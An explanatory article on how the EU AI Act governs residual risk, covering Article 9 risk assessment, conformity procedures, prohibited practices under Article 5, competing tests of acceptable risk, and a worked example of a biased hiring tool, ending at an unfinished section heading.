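# Stopping an AI system when no measure makes its risk acceptable

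## How an AI risk assessment reaches the decision to stop

AI risk management is the practice of finding the ways an AI system could do harm, reducing those risks, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Sometimes the risk is still too high after the developer has tried every measure it knows, and someone must decide what happens to the system.

Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants, and tests before release show that it marks down qualified people from one ethnic group. The engineers retrain it on better data, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. They add a warning to the manual and a human reviewer, who agrees with the software almost every time. The remaining risk is still above the company's own limit, and nobody has another idea for reducing it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classes such software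 as high-risk and sets out how the company must assess it. The Act has been in force since August 2024, though only part of it applies so far.

### Harm, hazard, risk and measure

The vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is a short guide for people who draft safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A measure is any action or means that removes a hazard or reduces a risk, such as a safer design, training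 or supervision. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the measures are in place.

In the hiring example, the hazard is the skewed ranking, and the harm is that a qualified applicant does not get the job. The human reviewer was supposed to limit the harm but mostly failed to. Guide 51's definition of harm fits this case badly because nobody is injured and nothing is damaged. The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, repeat the guide's formula for risk almost word for word but do not define harm. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis of the draft law, proposed defining harm as any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, which would include discrimination.

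### The assessment loop

Guide 51 arranges the work as a loop. The assessor first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then the intended use and the misuse that can be predicted from human behaviour. Next, the assessor identifies the hazards at every stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. In the guide, "tolerable" and "acceptable" mean the same thing, and both depend on the current values of society. If the risk is too high, the assessor reduces it and evaluates it again.

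Risk reduction has a fixed order of priority. Safer design comes first, because protection built into the product is likely to keep working. Guards and protective devices come second, because even good ones can fail or people can bypass them. Information for users comes last, and ISO/IEC does not allow it to replace the other two because users might not follow it. The assessor also has to check that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

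Schuett argued that Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, follows the same pattern although the Act never refers to the guide. Schuett was reading the draft of 2021, but the steps survive in the current text, the European Commission's *Article 9*. Providers, meaning roughly the companies that develop and market a system, must:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
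2. estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate other risks that show up in data from the system's use after release;
4. adopt measures against the risks they have identified.

The measures follow the guide's order: design as far as is technically feasible, then mitigation and control, then information and training for the organisations that use the system. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. This matters for the decision to stop because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system passes.

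Schuett illustrated the loop with a language model that produces toxic text. The provider first fine-tunes the model, training it further on selected examples. If that is not enough, it adds a safety filter, and it informs and trains users about the remaining risk. It reassesses the risk after each round. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the provider documents the decision and the process is complete. Otherwise, it must take further measures. Schuett considered two full rounds the bare minimum, one during development and one before deployment.

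The loop can end without success at this re-evaluation. The last step of ISO/IEC's procedure is to reduce an intolerable risk "until it becomes tolerable", with no instruction for a risk that never does. Read literally, the procedure would then continue forever. Schuett concludes that a provider that cannot reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level must stop development and deployment. He concedes in a footnote that Article 9 does not state this explicitly, but writes that it "seems to be a logical consequence of the process".

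This reading of the loop is hard to fault, because a procedure that permits release only at an acceptable risk cannot lead to release at an unacceptable one. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop, because nothing in the loop marks the point at which a provider has run out of measures. Engineers can always propose another round of training, so a project can stay one measure short of acceptable risk indefinitely without the provider ever having to decide whether to stop.

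### Who checks the system before release

The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. The provider must run the Article 9 process. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

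High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The second is AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. AI belongs to this second group if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs an outside assessment.

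Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 9. There are two main procedures for this assessment. The provider then affixes the CE marking to indicate that the system conforms.

Internal control is the lighter of the two procedures, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces it in full in four short points. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after release match the documentation. No outside body takes part, and the procedure includes no step for refusal.

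The second procedure brings in a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, with full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters only after other ways of checking have failed. The body must issue a certificate if the system conforms, and otherwise must refuse one and give detailed reasons. After a refusal, the provider can change the system and apply again, but it must first retrain the system if the fault lay in the training data.

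The procedure depends on the kind of system. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", has since rewritten those for regulated products.

| Kind of system | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
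| Biometric systems, where those standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Notified body |
| All other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8), including hiring software | Internal control |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section B, which since July 2026 include machinery | No assessment under the AI Act; the product's own law governs |

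Harmonised standards are European technical standards that give a provider who follows them a presumption of conformity. Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. A public supervisory authority replaces the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. Makers of regulated products can keep any self-assessment option in the law on their products only if they have applied standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements.

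For most of the listed uses, the people who decide whether the residual risk is acceptable work for the company that wants to sell the system. In the hiring case, nobody outside the company has to review the test results before the first customer gets the software. The European Commission can also require a notified body's involvement in these cases, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

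### The forms a halt can take

A decision to stop can come at any point in a system's life, and its form changes with the stage.

The earliest way to stop is not to start. A first pass through the loop needs little more than a description of the intended use, and if that already shows a risk nobody knows how to reduce, the organisation can drop the idea before building anything. The next option is to pause development, keeping the work so that it can resume if someone finds a new measure. Both decisions lie largely with the developer. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This exemption is hard to reconcile with Schuett's view that a provider must stop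 development as well as deployment.

Refusing release means neither placing a finished system on the market nor putting it into service, the two legal events that count as release here. Placing on the market is the first supply of the system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service includes first use by the company that built the system, so a firm that writes hiring software releases it when its own recruiters first use it, even if the firm never sells a copy.

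A provider may prefer to release a high-risk system to a few users and watch what happens. Under the Act's definitions, the first commercial supply of the system, even to one customer, counts as placing it on the market, so the provider must satisfy the full requirements. The exception is a temporary test in real-world conditions, which does not count as release if the provider meets the Act's conditions for such tests.

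After releasing a system, a provider can withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's text defines withdrawal as "any measure aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. For a system that deployers already have, recall is any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the software company withdraws its product, distributors stop supplying it, but an employer who installed it last year can keep using it to rank applicants unless the company also recalls it.

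The last form is shutting down a system in use. The Act has no separate term for it. When the software runs on the provider's own servers, recall and shutdown are the same, because the provider disables the system by cutting off access. A deployer can also stop using a system while the provider continues to sell it. In 2022 the Czech Presidency of the Council, then leading the member states' negotiations, proposed a definition of a system's lifecycle that ended in "retirement", after which nobody could use the system. Schuett records the proposal, but the Act's list of definitions does not include it.

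### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties described above do not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III uses, according to the consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Union's amending regulation. These dates cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements they must meet (including Article 9) and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 43, on conformity assessment, was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026, but the requirements that systems are assessed against do not apply yet.

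Other parts of the Act do apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The bans on certain AI practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, on 2 August 2025. Transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of all three sets of rules began. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes without consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

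The delay also has a lasting effect. Under the European Union's amended text, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. If the hiring company sells its first copy in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling the software to private employers without ever carrying out an Article 9 assessment. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the provider and the deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

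## What "unacceptable risk" means

The word "unacceptable" has two meanings in AI regulation. A legislature can judge a whole kind of use unacceptable and ban it, as the EU did in Article 5 of the AI Act. An assessor can judge one particular system unacceptable because its residual risk is still too high after the provider has tried every measure. An assessor would have to judge the biased hiring software, since the Act does not ban software that ranks job applicants.

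The official label "unacceptable risk" can add to the confusion because it is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), it is the highest of four risk levels and covers only the practices in Article 5. A system outside Article 5 can still have a risk that is unacceptable in the ordinary sense, and the Act does not ban every system that has one.

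### A ban on a practice and a verdict on a system

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) distinguishes the abstract assessment the EU legislature made when it set the Act's risk levels from the concrete assessments providers and deployers make of their own systems. The legislature chose to avoid the risk of the practices in Article 5 altogether. For high-risk systems, it chose to reduce the risk and left providers to determine whether the reduction is enough.

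Article 5 therefore bans any system that fits the description in the law, and nobody has to find that the particular system's residual risk is too high. No engineering result, such as a low error rate, lifts the ban, and neither does a large public benefit. Violations carry the Act's most severe fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

A verdict on a single system can change with the evidence, such as test results. If the hiring company's engineers find a training method that closes the gap between ethnic groups, the same software can pass. The provider usually reaches the verdict itself, because most high-risk systems go through internal control. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and the capability thresholds of frontier AI developers also concern individual systems.

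The contrast is less clear in practice. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *Prohibited practices* that the listed practices inherently violate fundamental rights, but also that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Some of the bans include a risk test. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people, for instance, covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so someone has to estimate the probability of that harm, as Gasiola and colleagues point out. But once an authority finds that significant harm is likely and the other conditions hold, the provider cannot then argue that the risk is acceptable.

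Mitigation can keep an AI system from becoming a prohibited practice, but it does not excuse a system that is already prohibited. For example, the European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards so that it does not manipulate users in harmful ways.

### The prohibited practices

Article 5 originally listed eight practices, and the 2026 amendment added two. The table follows the current text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

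| Point | Prohibited practice | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort behaviour | Same condition |
| (ba), new | Generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | A provider whose system has another purpose breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate |
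| (bb), new | Generating child sexual abuse material | Same limit for providers; defences under national law, for example for criminal investigations |
| (c) | Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| (d) | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Does not cover support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
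| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | None |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Three listed purposes, under conditions |

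The European Commission's guidelines predate the amendment and cover only the eight original bans. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but on most points they are still the most detailed interpretation available. The bans apply to open-source systems, but not to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. They also cover misuse by deployers, so an employer who uses a general-purpose system to read the emotions of staff breaks the ban even if the provider's terms of use prohibit doing so.

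Most systems exempted from an Article 5 ban still count as high-risk, according to the guidelines. For example, software that infers workers' emotions for safety reasons is not banned, but it is subject to the Article 9 process, which requires the provider to judge its residual risk.

The two new bans work differently from the older ones. The European Union added them because systems that produce fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material had spread widely since it adopted the Act. If a provider builds a system to generate such material, the ban applies regardless of any filters, but it does not cover intimate images to which the depicted person has explicitly consented. For systems with other purposes, such as general image generators, the ban depends on the safeguards. It applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical modification,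 and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent this and correct misuse.

The amendment's explanatory recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Under the recitals, these measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This test is very close to a judgement about residual risk. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) accurately describes the rule on intimate images as a conditional ban. The condition also creates a stop rule, since a provider may not release an image generator that foreseeably produces this material if the provider can find no adequate safeguard.

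A deployer breaks the new bans only if it uses a system in order to generate the prohibited material, not if the system produces that material by accident.

### Live biometric identification

Live remote biometric identification is a hard case because Article 5 bans it and then lets it back in. In a typical system, cameras in a station compare the faces of everyone passing with a police database and report a match at once, without those people taking any active part. Police may not use such a system in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

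1. a targeted search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. locating or identifying suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, police may use the system only in a member state that has passed a law allowing it. They must first assess its impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each use, after considering how serious and likely the harm would be without the system and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation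 if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

The ban responds to serious harms. The European Commission cites the Act's recitals on the feeling of constant surveillance, the discouragement of public assembly, biased errors, and the lack of time to check a match before acting on it. The legislature nevertheless concluded that a narrow set of needs outweighs these harms. A ban on a whole practice would normally rule out weighing harms against benefits. Under this one, police may not use the system until someone outside the force approves, and each approval covers a single use rather than the product.

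This ban covers only use, so the product can still be sold legally as a high-risk system. A provider could therefore correctly find the system's residual risk acceptable even though police in a country without an authorising law are not allowed to use it.

The ban also depends on timing. It covers live identification, such as police scanning every visitor entering a concert. Article 5 does not prohibit police from running the same software on the recordings after an incident, though extra safeguards apply. The guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Using recordings gives police more time to check a match, but the software still searches the visitors' faces.

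### Three test cases

Article 5 of the EU AI Act would prohibit a city from using AI to score residents' trustworthiness based on overdue library books, late tax payments and how often they volunteer, then withdrawing benefits from those with the lowest scores. The European Commission gives almost the same example. Losing one's benefits is out of proportion to an overdue book, so the prohibition would apply even if the data were accurate and secure, no ethnic group did worse than another, an official reviewed every score, and residents could appeal. The official's review would not exempt the system as long as the AI score played a sufficiently important role in the decision.

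This result is consistent with the guidelines' statement that appropriate safeguards can help to keep a scoring system outside the ban, because the safeguards that matter most here change the practice itself. The deployer uses only data related to the purpose of the score and keeps the consequences proportionate. A city that did this would be replacing social scoring with something like an ordinary check on benefit claims, rather than making social scoring safe. Even this ban requires some judgement about what is proportionate, and the provider and deployer have to show that their practice is justified if an authority asks.

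The hiring software is the opposite case. Using software for this purpose is lawful, and a competitor's product may pass every test. The only reason to stop this one is that the company's own tests still found a gap after retraining, warnings and human review. The company can reconsider whenever it has a new measure to try.

"Lawful" here means only that Article 5 does not ban the practice. According to the same guidelines, other EU law, including anti-discrimination law, still applies to systems the AI Act permits. An employer who uses the software could break anti-discrimination law today, a year before the Article 9 duties begin. If the company began scoring applicants on their social lives, using data unrelated to the job, the practice might also meet the conditions for social scoring, which Article 5 prohibits.

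The third case is a handheld scanner that foragers use to check whether a mushroom is edible, and that sometimes identifies a deadly one as safe. Article 5 does not list it, and identifying mushrooms is not among the high-risk uses. Assuming that no product law in Annex I requires an outside assessment of it, the scanner falls into the Act's lowest risk level. Gasiola and colleagues describe that level as a residual category whose risks the legislature deems acceptable. That abstract judgement is plainly wrong for this scanner.

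An assessor who examined the scanner would call its risk unacceptable, but the AI Act does not require the maker to appoint an assessor, so other laws have to address that risk. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, and authorities have powers over AI systems that present a risk.

### The argument over banning whole categories

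Supporters of bans argue that some harms should never be weighed against benefits. The European Commission describes a tax authority that profiles child benefit claimants using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and compares this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authority cuts off payments, demands money back and drives many families into severe hardship. An assessor might weigh the fraud prevented against the hardship caused and look for a better threshold. A supporter of the ban would object to weighing them at all, because doing so assumes that saving money for some people can make up for violating the dignity of others.

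Another argument for bans is that judging every system separately is expensive, and the judge is often the company that wants to sell it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers choose a way of measuring risk that puts their system in a lower class. They found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Act's original impact assessment or the Commission's guidelines. Two honest assessors could therefore combine the same probability and severity differently and reach opposite results, and a dishonest one could pick whichever combination gives the result they want. A ban gives the provider fewer numbers to adjust, though the provider can still argue about definitions.

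Critics reply that categories also cover harmless systems. The exceptions in Article 5 show how easily this happens. Without the exception for labelling biometric datasets, the ban on sorting people by race could have covered the tools that developers use to check whether their training data represent every ethnic group. Testers who try to make an image generator produce child abuse material to check its safeguards need a defence against the ban on generating it. Other harmless uses may still lack a clear exception. For example, an employer might want to give an autistic employee software that helps interpret colleagues' expressions in meetings, but could not be sure that this counts as a medical reason.

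Lists also miss new dangers. The first bans took effect in February 2025 without naming apps that undress people in photographs. An explicit ban on those apps followed in December 2026, and it required a new regulation. The European Commission also says that the bans should be interpreted narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. A narrow interpretation spares more harmless systems but also leaves out more harmful ones.

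Bans work best when a system's purpose is itself harmful, as with the city's trustworthiness score, because removing the harm would stop the system from doing its job. They work poorly for general tools. The same image generator can produce a medical illustration or a fake nude of a classmate, so a flat ban on systems that can produce the nude would also have prevented the illustration. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights organisation, supported a ban on AI-generated sexual abuse but wanted it to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, partly to protect open-source development. The legislature wrote a similar limit for general tools into the new bans, so providers of these tools must again decide whether their safeguards are good enough.

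## Residual risk and who judges it acceptable

Because of two recent bans, makers of image generators have to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Providers of high-risk systems have to make a similar decision in every assessment. Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, their measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges the risk, how high it may be or what method to use.

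### The wording of Article 9(5)

The system's overall risk must be judged acceptable, as well as the risk from each hazard, because several small risks can fall on the same people. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants slightly more often than others, and does the same to applicants over 55 and to people writing in a second language. Each gap may look tolerable alone, but a disabled 60-year-old who writes in a second language could face all three, and the article has no rule for combining them.

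It ranks the measures in Guide 51's order: design first, then safeguards such as human review of rejections, then information and training. The European Commission's current text also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect deployers to have. For example, a manual that explains error rates in statistical notation would be little help to a recruiter who has never studied statistics.

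The article does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, so the provider of hiring software judges this first, through internal control. An authority or a court may later disagree.

### Five tests of acceptability

Lawyers and safety engineers use several tests to decide when a risk is acceptable, and the tests can produce opposite results for the same system.

Reduction "as far as possible" sounds like the strictest standard. The provider must keep reducing the risk for as long as it can, and on a narrow reading it cannot use cost as a reason to stop. Reduction "as far as technically feasible" has no exception for cost either, but in Article 9(5) it applies only to design and development. A provider could meet it by using every known training method, without paying anyone to read each application.

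The classic explanation of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from English court cases. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that ALARP generally excuses a provider from a measure only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit test is more lenient, because a provider can refuse any measure that costs even slightly more than the harm it prevents. In some versions of ALARP, the disproportion needed to excuse a provider grows with the risk, so a provider must spend more, relative to the benefit, to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a nuisance.

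All three are tests of effort, so a provider passes by showing that it has done enough, however much risk is left. Under a benefit-risk test, the provider instead compares the level of remaining risk with the good the system does. Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk also concerns the level of risk, but refers to the current values of society. Schuett interprets those values in light of Article 9's purpose, as a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. He adds that providers may want to consider their own risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to take on. These two standards can conflict, since a company racing a competitor may be willing to take on more risk than the people its system affects.

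Tests of effort and tests of level diverge most when no measures are left to try. A provider that has tried everything passes every test of effort, even if the remaining risk is enormous, but the system can still fail a test of level. Conversely, a tiny risk may be well within what society tolerates and still fail a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" because someone knows a way to make it smaller.

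### From the 2021 proposal to the Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required both effort to reduce risk and an acceptable level of residual risk. The European Parliament proposed amendments in 2023, and the final text includes only some of them.

| Point | Proposal, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement on residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
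| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Measures | Suitable | Appropriate and targeted | Appropriate and targeted |
| Outside participation | None | Experts and external stakeholders, when relevant | None |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against the measures | Not mentioned |

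The Council, which represents the member states, added a limit that remains in Article 9(3). The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information.

Before the final negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that the 2021 wording was unworkable. A duty to reduce risk as far as possible has the same gap as the assessment loop, because it doesn't specify when developers should stop reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected companies to stop anyway because of the cost, and then to hide that reason.

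Their evidence came from medical devices. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, once treated the European duty to reduce risk as far as possible as equivalent to ALARP. The European Commission objected in 2010. The 2012 European edition then made clear that manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group of notified bodies reported that this left uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers now point to the state of the art to show that they have done everything possible, and "state of the art" seems to mean something close to good industry practice.

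Industry practice is a poor standard for judging whether an AI system's risk is acceptable, because companies can change it for commercial reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's decision in early 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept so that OpenAI would not outcompete it.

The argument about the missing end point is stronger than the evidence from medical devices. The reactions of a trade group and some consultants show that companies found the strict rule confusing and worked around it, but not that devices became less safe or that patients lost access to useful ones.

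Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's version because "reasonably" would bring in principles that courts already use in negligence cases, where they weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. They concede that a company deciding what is reasonable will tend to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. To counter this, they propose giving risk more weight than cost, as ALARP does, and involving regulators and the people affected in the judgement. The legislature did not adopt the word "reasonably" or the reference to outside stakeholders.

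### What the medical-device rules add

The current EU regulation on medical devices still requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but adds "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". ISO's guidance on its standard gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering the power would reduce the risk of injury, but below a certain level the device no longer works, so the manufacturer does not have to lower it that far. The guidance also allows a manufacturer to consider whether a measure would make the device too expensive and therefore unavailable, though not as an excuse for unnecessary risk.

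Besides meeting the duty to reduce risk, a medical device must have an acceptable overall balance of benefit and risk, so it can fail even if nobody could make it safer. The 2021 AI proposal repeats much of the medical-device wording but omits the reference to benefits, and the enacted Article 9 omits it too.

A benefit-risk test fits medicine better than hiring. The patient who risks a burn from the electrosurgical unit also benefits from the operation. With hiring software, the applicants risk being wrongly rejected, while the employer saves recruiters' time. A provider that counted those savings as a benefit would be using one group's gain to justify another group's loss. The test works better if the software is fairer than the recruiters it replaces, because the applicants then benefit too.

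### Whether the enacted text means ALARP

In *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the final Act through the principle that risks should be reduced "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Safety engineers who use ALARP often divide risks into three bands: intolerable, tolerable only if reduced as low as reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable. Teichmann places prohibited practices in the top band, high-risk systems in the middle and minimal-risk systems at the bottom. On this reading, a provider of a high-risk system would have to keep reducing the risk until further measures became grossly disproportionate to the reduction they would achieve.

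Some of the enacted wording supports this. Measures must be "appropriate and targeted", and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing them. These phrases would be strange if providers had to adopt every conceivable measure regardless of cost.

The objection is that Article 9 contains neither "reasonably practicable" nor "grossly disproportionate", the terms of ALARP's test. Its standard for design is technical feasibility, which on its face has nothing to do with cost. Parliament proposed the word "reasonably" for this judgement, but the final text omits it. The word "appropriate" could equally support an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would require less of providers. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the article does not apply until December 2027.

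ALARP is a sensible guide to how much effort Article 9 requires, but it does not explain what makes a risk acceptable. A provider can show that every remaining measure is grossly disproportionate and still have a dangerous system. Teichmann appears to accept this for discrimination, since he also argues that residual bias would probably be unacceptable if it produced systematic discrimination. He bases that conclusion on the right to non-discrimination, so the cost of further measures would not change it.

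### A worked example

Suppose a hiring tool screens 2,000 disabled applicants a year. It wrongly rejects 12% of them, or 240 people, compared with 4% of other applicants. At a 4% rate, it would wrongly reject 80 disabled applicants, so the excess is 160 people. Before testing, the provider set a limit of one percentage point for the gap between the two rates, or an excess of 20 people.

The provider retrains the tool and then adds a human reviewer, who reverses 40% of the wrongful rejections in both groups.

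| Stage | Disabled applicants wrongly rejected | Others wrongly rejected | Gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 12% (240 people) | 4% | 8 points | 160 people |
| After retraining | 9% (180 people) | 4% | 5 points | 100 people |
| After human review | 5.4% (108 people) | 2.4% | 3 points | 60 people |
| Limit | | | 1 point | 20 people |

The tool is still two points over the limit. Suppose retraining can do no more, but a second reviewer could recheck every disabled applicant who remains rejected and would reverse another 40% of the wrongful rejections. That would spare about 43 people a wrongful rejection and reduce the excess to about 17, just inside the limit. It would cost €430,000 a year, or about €10,000 for each wrongful rejection prevented.

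A provider that puts a value of €5,000 on a lost chance at a job would reject this measure under an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP it would probably have to pay, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Under "as far as possible" it would have to pay whatever the price, and then look for the next measure. The duty to do what is technically feasible through design would not require the second reviewer.

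Suppose the second review is impossible because the employer does not know which applicants are disabled. Many applicants do not disclose a disability. If nobody can think of another measure, the verdicts change.

| Test | Second review available but not adopted | No measure left |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own limit | Fails | Fails |
| As far as possible | Fails | Passes |
| As far as technically feasible (design only) | Passes | Passes |
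| ALARP | Probably fails | Passes |
| Benefit against risk | Depends on the alternative | Depends on the alternative |
| Society's current values | Probably fails | Probably fails |

In the right-hand column, an excess of 60 people passes every test of effort only because the provider has no more ideas for reducing it, even though the applicants are no better off than in the middle column.

The benefit-risk result depends on how recruiters would perform without the tool. The tool spares 40 disabled people a year if recruiters alone would produce an excess of 100 wrongful rejections, but doubles the excess if they would produce only 30. The provider may not know which is true, since few employers measure their recruiters' errors.

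The verdict under society's values is based on Teichmann's point about systematic discrimination. By that standard, the provider's original limit is also doubtful, because it accepts in advance that 20 more disabled people will lose out each year than if the tool treated everyone equally well.

### Passing by moving the limit

The provider could also pass without improving anything, by raising the limit to four points. That limit would allow an excess of up to 80 people, and the tool would comply comfortably. Article 9(8) requires providers to define their metrics and thresholds before testing, but they can write a new limit into the plan for the next version and test that version already knowing roughly what result to expect. The thresholds must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, but the article does not settle whether four points is appropriate for hiring.

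A change of metric is harder to notice. The human reviewer narrowed the gap in wrongful rejections from five percentage points to three, but corrected the same share of errors in both groups, so disabled applicants are still 2.25 times as likely as others to be wrongly rejected. The provider could instead describe the same results by the share of applicants who were not wrongly rejected, 94.6% of disabled applicants and 97.6% of the others, and advertise that disabled applicants do 97% as well as everyone else.

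Gasiola and colleagues show that even "probability" involves this kind of choice, because it depends on which event the assessor counts. The tool has a 5.4% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular disabled applicant, but a practically 100% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one during the year.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn that providers could have an incentive to collect less data. Some statisticians would estimate an event's probability as zero if it has never occurred in the data. If the provider tested the tool on only 20 disabled applicants, it would have about a one in three chance of seeing no wrongful rejections, and it could then report a rate of zero. A cautious assessor would use the upper end of the plausible range, about 14% in this case. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make it harder to publish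 only the flattering one.

### The draft European standard

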